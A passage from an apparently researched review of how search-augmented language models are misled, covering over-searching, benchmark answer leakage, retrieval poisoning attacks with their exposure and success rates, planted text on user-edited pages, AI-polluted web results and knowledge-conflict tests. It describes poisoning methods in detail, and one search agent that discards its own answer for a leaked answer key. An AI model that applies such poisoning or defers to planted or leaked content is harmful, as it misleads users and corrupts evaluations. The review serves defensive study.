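The audit also tests only false claims, so a chatbot that denied every recent event would do extremely well. Search could make a chatbot repeat more false claims and still make it more accurate about the news as a whole, but the audit would measure only the increase in false claims.

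To isolate the effect of search, researchers need to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, made this comparison with nine models, using a copy of Wikipedia for the searches. Half of their 1,188 questions had a proper answer. For the rest, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", the right response was to say that the question had no proper answer or to ask for clarification.

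With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%. On the unanswerable ones, their success rate fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search seems to make models slightly more willing to answer when they shouldn't, even without polluted pages. The effect is far too small to explain why refusals dropped from 31% to zero, although unanswerable questions, such as those about tiger eggs, are an imperfect stand-in for questions about the news.

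### Telling memory from search

A link beside an answer doesn't prove that the answer came from that page, because the model may have learned it in training and then searched for a page to cite. Researchers can learn more by changing what the system can access and checking whether its answers change.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to three search agents from Perplexity, which look up sources before answering. They used Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, and two other standard tests. For about 3% of the exam's questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with answers from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI datasets.

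When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. That changes the score on the whole exam by half a percentage point at most, but the agents' behaviour is more worrying. In one logged case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the leaked answer key and adopted it. The key happened to be right, but an agent that defers to anything resembling an answer key would presumably also accept a false one.

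Han and colleagues also tried switching search off, and limiting it to pages published before each test's release. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent on Humanity's Last Exam. With the date limit, scores were between those with no search and those with unrestricted search, so newer pages were helping too. Some of those pages may have leaked answers, and others may have been legitimate sources. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, neither change made much difference, which suggests that the models were answering mostly from training.

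*LiveBrowseComp* examines whether search agents discover answers by searching or merely confirm what they learned in training. It first uses an older test, BrowseComp, whose questions are supposed to require long web searches. With no tools, one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

They then gave six models a working search tool, but removed from its collection every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The models solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8%.

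The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had read. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The new test removes the advantage of memory by asking about recent, little-known facts. Models with search scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower on it than on BrowseComp. The two sets of questions seem about equally hard in themselves, because people using a search engine solved 31% of the new ones and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. Much of the models' success on BrowseComp therefore probably came from knowing what to look for.

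*LiveBrowseComp* calls this problem "intrinsic knowledge dependence". The term fits how the models choose their queries better than how they respond to the results. A model that depended on its memory would keep its answer when a search found no support for it, but these models usually didn't. That may be partly because many of their answers were lucky guesses, right in only one attempt out of four. A model would probably be less likely to abandon a well-known fact. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often the models gave a false answer instead and how often they gave none.

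Even so, the experiment suggests that having learned the right answer in training gives a model little protection when a search returns only bad pages. An attacker may not need a particularly convincing page if enough poor pages can push the good ones out of the results.

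## How polluted pages reach the model through search

Exposure, the chance that a search returns a polluted page, depends on who can add pages to the collection, how the search tool ranks them and how many good pages compete with the polluted one. Several well-known poisoning experiments raise exposure close to 100%, so their success rates mostly measure what models do after reading a polluted page.

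### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition is that the search step returns the text for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when given only that text. These correspond roughly to exposure and adoption.

The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard question sets. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five short texts supporting it to a collection of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Their attacker could add texts but could not read the collection or query the model. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets, and GPT-4 did about as badly.

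The system retrieved only five texts per question, so five planted texts could fill the results even in a collection of millions. In the first set, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model rarely had a true text to compare them with. The millions of other texts offered little protection because few of them were about the question.

Matching the question and making the false claim both contributed to the attack's success. Texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled nearly all the places in the search results, yet the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer only 3% of the time in the first set. False passages that the researchers had not tailored to the question filled about half the places and produced the chosen answer 69% of the time.

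### Why the open web is different

The success rate of about 90% doesn't carry over to the open web, where an attacker can't write to the search engine's index. The attacker has to publish or edit a page, wait for the search engine to index it, and get it to outrank legitimate pages. In the system that Zou and colleagues attacked, rank depended only on how closely a text matched the question. Commercial search engines also use signals that are harder to fake, such as links from other sites. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of deep-research agents, note that getting pages to rank well is difficult enough to support an industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

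*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes a more realistic attacker, who can't change the ranking and doesn't control government sites or Wikipedia. But it still assumes that at least one planted page appears in the results for every targeted query, so it measures how often models adopt claims from planted pages and not how often searches return those pages.

The attacker also doesn't know exactly what the assistant will search for, since the model writes its own queries, but guessing a few of the words can be enough. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question in a collection of 5,183 scientific documents. They measured only whether search returned the planted documents, without having a model answer the questions. For long questions, an attacker who knew only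 two of the significant words, about a fifth of them, got a planted document into the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5%. Both figures would probably be much lower for a popular subject on the web, where far more real pages would share those words.

Planted pages also have to compete with pages that give the right answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack, then added more correct texts to the collection. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the original collection, 11% after a medium-sized addition and 3% after a large one. The extra texts pushed many planted ones out of the results, and they probably also made the model less likely to rely on those that remained. The most resilient of the benchmark's 13 attacks still succeeded 20% of the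 time after the large addition.

PoisonedRAG's findings therefore apply better to data voids than to the web as a whole, because a few planted pages could fill the search results in a data void in much the same way.

### Pages that anyone can edit

Instead of getting a new page to rank well, an attacker can add text to one that already does. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this on three open research systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), which run many searches and write a report. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel an internet contract.

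Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users post the content. The systems also retrieved the same pages repeatedly. One product-comparison video appeared for 11 differently worded questions, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to predict the wording of any of them.

The researchers intercepted the Google results before they reached each system and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the extract from one frequently retrieved page. They did not post anything online.

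| System | Exposure | Invented name mentioned, if exposed | Invented name mentioned, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck. That is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time the search returned it. But the table suggests that exposure was not the bottleneck for mentions of the invented name, since all three systems were more likely to retrieve the altered text than to repeat the name after retrieving it.

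For medical supplements, the attack was limited more by how seldom the altered text reached the system than by how the system responded to it. The researchers tested 460 questions about supplements after moderators of a Reddit forum on the topic reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there. The altered text reached the system for 21.5% of the questions. In 46.5% of those cases, or 10% of all the questions, the system's report recommended a compound that doesn't exist. The questions were more varied than those in the main test, so a single page came up less often.

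Burying the planted text in a long page did little to reduce its effect. When the systems received whole Reddit threads with a planted passage at the end, the passage made up at most about 4% of the retrieved text. They still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved the passage.

The experiment made the attack easier in some ways. The researchers chose which page to alter by watching the systems' searches, and they assumed that no moderator would delete the planted text before the search engine indexed it. The systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. But the planted text always came last on the page, where it is easiest to miss. Because the restaurant it described was invented, the text didn't contradict anything the model had learned in training, so these results don't show how well knowledge from training protects against false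 claims about real things.

The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without polluting the live web, so they counted how often those systems cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, or three citations in 176 reports. Either OpenAI's search rarely returns such pages, which would protect users, or the system reads them without citing them, which wouldn't. Citation counts alone can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

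### One bad page among real results

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 test cases for *SafeSearch*, covering misinformation, hidden advertising, biased content, harmful advice and prompt injection. For each case, they generated one unreliable page and added it to the end of a list of five real Google results, so every search exposed the model to an unreliable page.

The effect of the bad page varied widely among the 17 models. It led to the unsafe answer in 90.5% of tests for GPT-4.1-mini when the system searched for the user's own words, and in 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model could run its own searches. Misinformation was the hardest category for models to resist, ahead of prompt injection.

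Two design choices push these rates up. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also dated each false claim after the models' training cutoffs, so what the models learned in training could seldom contradict it directly. The best models probably resisted by comparing the bad page with the other results and judging how trustworthy it looked. A bad page that contradicts a well-known fact should be easier to reject.

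More searching also lowered the rate. With the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, it fell from 90.5% to 77.8% when the model could search up to three times, and to 57.4% in a system built for longer research. When the researchers required nine searches, it fell to 36.7%. When the model could choose how many searches to run, it usually stopped early, and raising the limit to nine made almost no difference.

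But the bad page appeared only in the first search, and later searches returned only real results. On the live web, later searches can find more bad pages too. Dong and colleagues checked 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary queries and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites, though pages from these sites aren't necessarily false. If each result had an independent 4.3% chance of coming from such a site, a list of five would include at least one about 20% of the time (1 − 0.957⁵), and three such lists would include at least one 48% of the time. Because low-quality pages cluster on certain subjects, the risk is lower for most questions and much higher for a few.

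Dong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases (4.6%), often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. They chose obscure questions without settled answers, where poor sources are more common, so this rate is probably too high for health questions in general. It is still useful evidence because nobody had planted anything in the search results.

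### How the search tool's design changes exposure

Search tools differ mainly in how they match a query to a page. Keyword search looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Vector search, which Lewis and colleagues used, compares meaning.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 combinations of search method, collection, model and other settings. Vector search was 4 percentage points less likely than keyword search to retrieve a planted passage, and a method that follows links between related documents was 17 points less likely. The planted passages were written to share words with the question, which probably made keyword search look worse than it would against other attacks.

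Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of exposure by about 9 percentage points, but in *SafeSearch*, giving the model more results made it safer. These findings are compatible because a longer list is more likely to include a bad page, but if the number of bad pages stays the same, each one competes with more good pages. Pereira and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a second, clean copy of the collection, which pushed planted passages down the ranking by 1.7 places on average. Most of that benefit disappeared when they poisoned both copies.

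Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, recommends "hybrid retrieval" as a defence, meaning keyword search combined with vector search, not a model with a search engine. Thornton made 50 attacks, each using a pair of planted documents, on a collection of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. Vector search alone returned both documents in its top five results in 38% of attacks, while hybrid retrieval never did.

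Those attacks were optimised only for vector search. When Thornton aimed them at keyword search too, hybrid retrieval returned both documents in all 25 trials. The paper reports success rates of only 20% to 44% because it counts an attack as successful only if the documents also stay out of the results for harmless questions. These trials used a sample of just 2,000 documents, so having fewer competing documents may explain part of the change. Sung and colleagues also tested hybrid retrieval, and planted documents reached the top ten results for 100% of questions in one collection and 91% in another.

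The same definition of success produced the paper's most reassuring result, that no attack succeeded on a Wikipedia collection. Thornton ran 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia documents, and every search method returned both planted documents every time. The attacks were counted as failures because the planted documents also turned up for nearly all the harmless questions. That would make them easier for an administrator to notice, but it would not protect anyone who asked a question before then. Even with a better definition, we could learn little about Wikipedia, which has millions of articles, from a sample of 2,000 documents.

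### Pollution without an attacker

Search results can also fill up with AI-written pages that nobody published to deceive a model. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this with 1,000 questions and ten real web pages for each. They added AI-written pages one at a time until 67% of the pool was AI-written, and measured how many of these pages reached the top ten results.

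In one version, the added pages imitated content farms, which combine existing pages into new articles designed to rank well. In the other, a model wrote pages without using the real pages, then replaced names and figures with plausible but wrong ones. The researchers compared keyword ranking with ranking by a small language model.

| AI-written share of the pool | Content-farm pages in top ten, keyword ranking | Content-farm pages in top ten, model ranking | Misleading pages in top ten, keyword ranking | Misleading pages in top ten, model ranking |
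|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

A random ranking would give AI-written pages the same share of the results as they have of the pool. Both methods therefore ranked content-farm pages higher than chance would, and misleading pages lower. Keyword ranking still gave misleading pages about 19% of the results at the highest level of pollution.

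Answers stayed about as accurate as before in the content-farm version, at around 68% to 70%. That isn't surprising, because the judging model found the right answer in 67% of the content-farm pages and only 52% of the real ones. But because many pages now repeat a few sources, an error in one source may appear in several results without anyone having checked it independently.

With misleading pages and keyword ranking, accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. The answering model cited almost none of these pages, so it seems not to have used most of them. The pages were also less harmful than the label "misleading" suggests, since 38% still contained the right answer.

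Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, studied a narrower loop, in which a model retrieves articles written from its own earlier answers. They began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. They had a model answer a question ten times from these pages and expand one or more of the answers into online articles. They then included those articles among the sources for the next round and repeated the process.

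In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. Asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first named a different set in each reply. After five rounds, every reply named the same people, including one who had appeared in half of the original answers. Another who had often appeared was no longer named. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different names, so the outcome depended largely on chance.

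Even one such article could start the collapse, because the model cited its own writing more often than other sources, including those written by other AIs. This preference remained after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. Without these articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

The study measures variety and doesn't test whether the replies are true. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, where identical replies would be a good sign. No new human writing entered the simulations. In two of the three designs, the search always returned the model's articles. The third was more realistic because those articles competed with the original pages for places in the results. Real search results would probably converge more slowly, if at all. But if a false claim got into one of the early articles, the same preference could help it persist.

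### What ranking can do before the model reads

Ranking works best as a defence when there are enough good pages to fill the results. It is much less effective at separating true pages from false ones. Filtering out clumsy writing may even favour planted text over honest comments. In the deep-research study, Zhang and colleagues found that extracts with planted text scored as slightly more fluent than ordinary user comments.

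Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that repeated nearly all of a question's words. This removed the planted documents that copied the whole question, but stricter versions of the rule could also remove much of the useful evidence. Re-ranking the results for variety did not reduce exposure. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to screen pages before they reached the answering model. It caught 44.2% of the bad pages and cut unsafe answers by about half, but most of the pages it caught had few features meant to make them look reliable.

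A search tool can also block whole categories of site or, more mildly, rank them lower. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight sites with user-written content, the average number of pages Co-STORM retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They describe blocking as harmful to quality, but an automatic quality score for Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The score may poorly reflect what blocking removes, such as first-hand accounts of cancelling a contract.

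Yu and colleagues achieved near-zero exposure by ranking pages with a language model. This is the best result among these defences, but running a model over every candidate page takes a lot of computation. They attribute the result to the model recognising low-quality pages. The ranking model may also have learned some of the answers in training and ranked pages that contradicted them lower. If so, trained knowledge would protect the system before the answering model read anything, but only on subjects covered in the ranking model's training. For an event after its training cutoff, the ranking model would have to rank a false report by its relevance and style, much as other rankers do.

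## How models choose between what they know and what they read

Models often adopt a false claim from a page in their context window, even when they learned the right answer in training. In the best-known test, from 2024, a leading model replaced its right answer with a false one in about 60% of cases.

### How a rational reader would weigh a page

Bayes' rule gives a standard to compare models with. Under this rule, new evidence multiplies the odds that a reader gives to a claim:

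odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a page like this would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if it were false. Suppose a reader gives the right answer a 95% chance and a false answer 5%, then reads a page that supports the false answer with a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds on the false answer go from 5:95 to 45:95, so its probability rises from 5% to about 32%. The reader should be less sure of the right answer but should still give it.

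If a second page makes the same claim and the reader treats it as independent, the odds go up ninefold again, to 405:95, and belief in the falsehood reaches about 81%. But if the second page copied the first, it adds no evidence, and belief should stay at 32%. A campaign that posts one claim on many sites works partly by getting readers to treat copies as independent evidence.

A single page can be enough to mislead a less certain reader. If the page's likelihood ratio is 9 in favor of the falsehood, a reader who starts out 60% sure of the truth ends up about 86% sure of the falsehood. Any reader who starts out less than 90% sure of the truth should switch to the falsehood.

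The ratio should be lower when someone has a motive to plant the claim. A company selling a useless supplement will praise it whether or not it works, so its praise is weak evidence. With a ratio of 2 instead of 9, one page raises the first reader's belief in the falsehood from 5% to only 9.5%.

A language model continues a text that contains a page and a question, and it has learned from other texts that answers tend to repeat the content of such pages. Developers often add an instruction to use the page. The model does not literally carry out Bayesian reasoning, and its answers may resemble the results of such reasoning or differ greatly from them, so researchers have to measure how closely they match.

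### ClashEval and its forerunners

Early studies, including two described in *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), disagreed about whether models favor what they learned in training or what they read. Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced facts in a passage with similar but incorrect ones and found that models strongly preferred what they had learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models could readily accept the passage or firmly keep their prior answers, depending on how the passage presented its claim. Swapping a name is probably a weak way to mislead a model, because the rest of the passage may still point to the original.

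ClashEval tests both kinds of mistake, following a wrong document and ignoring a right one. It has 1,294 questions in six domains: drug doses, news, Olympic records, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. (The counts for the separate domains add up to 1,278.) GPT-4o wrote each question from a real page. Wu and colleagues asked six models each question with no document, then with an extract from the page, then with falsified versions of the extract.

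The researchers varied how wrong the false information was. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the true number by factors from 0.1 to 10, and they moved years by up to a century. For names and places, the change could be slight (Miami might become Fort Lauderdale), significant (the invented Marisole) or comical ("Miameme").

| Model | Followed a false document, prior answer right | Kept its right prior answer | Followed a right document, prior answer wrong |
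|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

The first two columns do not add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a third answer, which Llama-3 did in 26% of these cases.

GPT-4o followed false documents almost twice as often as Claude Opus. The two models accepted corrections equally often when their own answers were wrong, so Claude Opus was better at telling which documents to believe, not just more suspicious of all of them. Prior bias, which means keeping a wrong answer when the document is right, was rare in every model, at 4% to 7%.

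The paper's summary table gives GPT-4o's context bias as 30.4%, half of the 60.8% above, and the figures for the other five models are also halved. The denominators appear to differ. The larger figure covers only cases where the model's prior answer was right, while the smaller one seems to include an equal number of cases where only the document was right. GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 61.5% fits this explanation, since it is the average of 32.7% and 90.3%. The 60.8% figure is the relevant one for how often a false page displaces a correct answer.

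Neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary searches. Wu and colleagues falsified far more documents than a search would normally return, and they usually gave the model only one document, so it had no others to compare it with.

### Bigger lies, surer answers and stricter prompts

Models were less likely to adopt a falsehood the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for a certain use. The original document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without seeing it. GPT-4o repeated the dose from a falsified version that gave 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. A rational reader would also find 300 mg harder to believe, but this means moderate lies are more effective, and a dose 50% too high can still hurt someone.

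Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their prior answers. For the three models where this was possible, Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. They grouped the answers into ten bands of confidence and fitted a straight line to the rates at which the model followed the document. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, meaning that a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 percentage points in how often the model followed the document.

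That is a weak response by the Bayesian standard. As confidence rises from 60% to 95%, adoption falls by about 16 percentage points with a slope of −0.45 and by 3.5 with a slope of −0.1. The rational reader's belief in the falsehood falls by 54 points over the same range, from 86% to 32%. The comparison is loose, because the ratio of 9 was invented and a degree of belief is not a rate of adoption. But unless the documents were much more convincing than a ratio of 9 implies, the models made too little use of their own confidence.

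The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. GPT-4o's average confidence on questions about places was 88%, but it answered only 57.5% of them correctly. Llama-3 averaged 73% confidence across all domains and got 23% right. A model that relied heavily on its confidence would often keep a wrong answer, so the weak link between confidence and choice may be partly beneficial. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between answers by comparing the model's confidence with and without the document.

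The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model followed the retrieved text. The standard prompt told the model to use the text to answer the question. A strict version forbade it to rely on earlier knowledge, and a loose version asked it to consider the text and use reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed the text less often with the loose prompt than with the strict one, and how often it did so fell more steeply as its confidence rose. A developer who writes a strict prompt to stop a model from making things up also removes some of the protection that training provides.

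Adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o followed the false one from 58.2% to 38.3%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, but its rate of using a correct document also fell, from 90.1% to 77.8%. Some of the apparent resistance to false documents may therefore have been difficulty finding the relevant document among five.

### Whether newer models resist better

Those six models are now old. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested several later ones on 3,629 questions about dated events. For each question, a Gemini model wrote a fluent, news-style passage supporting a false answer. The baseline prompt let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. The events before the cutoff date from January 2020 to April 2024, and those after it from November 2024 to April 2026.

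| Model | Adopted the false answer, events before the cutoff | Same events, told to check the passage and answer from it | Adopted the false answer, events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% |

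GPT-5.1 and o4-mini adopted less than half as many falsehoods about the older events as about the newer ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that trained knowledge limits the effect of a false page. The other three models tested on both periods showed a much smaller difference, between 8 and 14 percentage points.

Part of the gap between models comes from how much they had learned in training. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 answered 78% of the older questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 answered only 41%. But DeepSeek-V3 also often failed to use what it had learned. The paper's figures imply that it adopted the falsehood on about 63% of the questions it could answer correctly without a passage, compared with 92% of the rest. For GPT-5.1, the rate on questions it could answer without a passage must be between 30% and 55%.

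The middle column shows how an instruction to check passages can undo this protection. Lai and Huang told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini had rejected a passage that named Julián Castro, but it accepted the passage once it was given this instruction. The instruction gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge, and the model failed to detect a fluently written falsehood. GPT-5.1 also began to decline questions when the passage was true, and its accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to trained knowledge restored at least 82.5% of the correct answers that each model had lost on the older events, with almost no effect on accuracy with true passages.

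Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions that all five could already answer correctly, along with a document arguing for a wrong option. Some questions came from earlier tests, and others covered advanced psychology, economics and health. Overall, the models usually chose the document's answer in every question set except FaithEval, whose false claims were easy to spot. The GPT and Claude models kept their right answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models, whose weights anyone can download.

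We might expect models to resist medical misinformation, since companies have good reason to train them against it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 27 general health questions, such as whether duct tape removes warts, and 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments. Each prompt included one document. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the medical evidence when the user asked a neutral question.

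| Document | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Accurate web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Misleading web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| AI-written falsehood | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

Models answered almost no general health questions correctly after reading a single document that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer. GPT-5 did little better than GPT-4.1 on these questions, though it was misled less on COVID-19. The other four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed the same pattern.

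Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers gave COVID-19 special attention when they trained their models to be safe. Years of coverage may also have made the models more confident in their answers, which would fit ClashEval's finding about confidence. Four of the models also seem to have known more about COVID-19 to begin with, since their accuracy without a document was 9 to 29 percentage points higher on those questions. That probably doesn't explain the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which did about equally well on both sets of questions without a document. The documents may also have differed in how persuasive they were. When an accurate document accompanied the bad one, GPT-4.1 did much better, and the order of the two made little difference.

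Some newer models resist falsehoods better on subjects they know, but none of those tested does so reliably. None of these studies compared 2024 models with the newest ones on the same documents, and none tested Claude Opus 5. The falsehoods used in the tests have also become harder to spot. ClashEval included names like "Miameme", while the passages in FutureBench all had to be plausible, so any improvement in the models could be larger than the raw percentages show.

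### When accurate or irrelevant text displaces an answer

A document can displace a right answer without being false, as Mallen and colleagues found with GPT-3. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions about common misconceptions, with and without three passages for each question. Without passages, the model answered 74 questions correctly. With three passages from Wikipedia, it missed 28 of those 74. It missed 31 when one of the three passages was false, 34 when two were and 42 when all three were.

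On these numbers, the falsehoods seem to matter less than the mere presence of passages, but GPT-4o's wrong answers were more assertive when the passages were false. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer's assertiveness from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and the average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with the Wikipedia ones. The wrong answers with Wikipedia passages must therefore have averaged at most 0.4. So most wrong answers with false passages were confident, whereas most with Wikipedia passages were hedged, perhaps because those passages didn't settle the question.

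False passages are therefore considerably worse than Wikipedia passages, though both can make the model lose a right answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, lost 42% of its right answers with Wikipedia passages and 56% with false ones. The sample is small, and Yigit-Sert labelled the answers by hand, so a difference of three answers means very little.

Very long inputs can make a model rely more on its training. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, gave two small models a passage that contradicted their prior answers and surrounded it with more and more irrelevant text. As the input grew, up to around 120,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, the models gave their prior answers more often. This would help if the passage were false, but the models were probably just losing track of it, and they would lose track of a true correction in the same way.

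Improving how well a model reads can make it rely less on what it already knows. Fu and colleagues applied STRING, a method that helps models find information in long inputs. Accuracy rose when the text contained the right answer, but fell when the text was irrelevant or misleading and the model already knew the answer. Developers mostly test models on long inputs by hiding a fact in the text and asking for it, and a model can get better at that test while becoming easier to mislead.

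### Documents, users and the training of assistants

An assistant's user may also offer an opinion, which gives the model a third source besides its own knowledge and the documents it reads. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied all three sources in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from a test of common sense and a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt attributed a short statement of the right or wrong answer to a user, a document or both.

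When a document gave a wrong answer, the models kept their own correct answer only 31% of the time on average, compared with 41% when the wrong answer came from a user. When the models were wrong and the document was right, they accepted the correction 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable", meaning that they readily accept corrections but resist errors less than half the time. These averages include very small models, and most of the models had to answer the mathematics problems without writing out their working, which would leave them with weak prior answers. The GPT-4o models relied on their own knowledge much more than the others.

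The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased the influence of documents relative to users. In the Llama family, users had about 1.2 times as much influence as documents before this training and 0.85 times as much after it. Qwen3 models favoured documents even more when they reasoned at length before answering, so extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to accept what it reads.

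Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, studied how the position of false text in a conversation affects whether models adopt it. They compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, the part of later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, false text misled all four models most easily when it appeared in an earlier reply attributed to the assistant. After tuning, it misled three of them most easily when it appeared in a separate user message. Most models adopted the false text 5 to 8 percentage points more often when it was in its own user message than when it was in the same message as the question.

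Li and colleagues found that the later training shifted models towards documents, while Han, Jang and colleagues found that it shifted them towards users. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues put every statement inside the user's message and changed only the source they attributed it to. In both studies, the later training made models give more weight to material they were apparently meant to work with. A RAG system that pastes web pages into the user's message may therefore give those pages some of the authority of the user's request. A simple warning about misinformation helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the four open models.

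The wording of a user's question can also make a misleading page more persuasive. In the health study by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 50.9% of the time with a misleading page when the question leaned towards the truth, and 32.6% when it leaned towards the falsehood. Someone who searches for support for a mistaken belief is therefore more likely to get it, even if their wording doesn't change the search results.

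### Training models to follow documents

Some of this deference is deliberate. A company that connects a model to its price list wants the model to give the current price from the list, even if it learned an older one in training. Researchers call a model faithful if its answers follow the supplied text, and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "leakage" for answers that come from trained knowledge instead.

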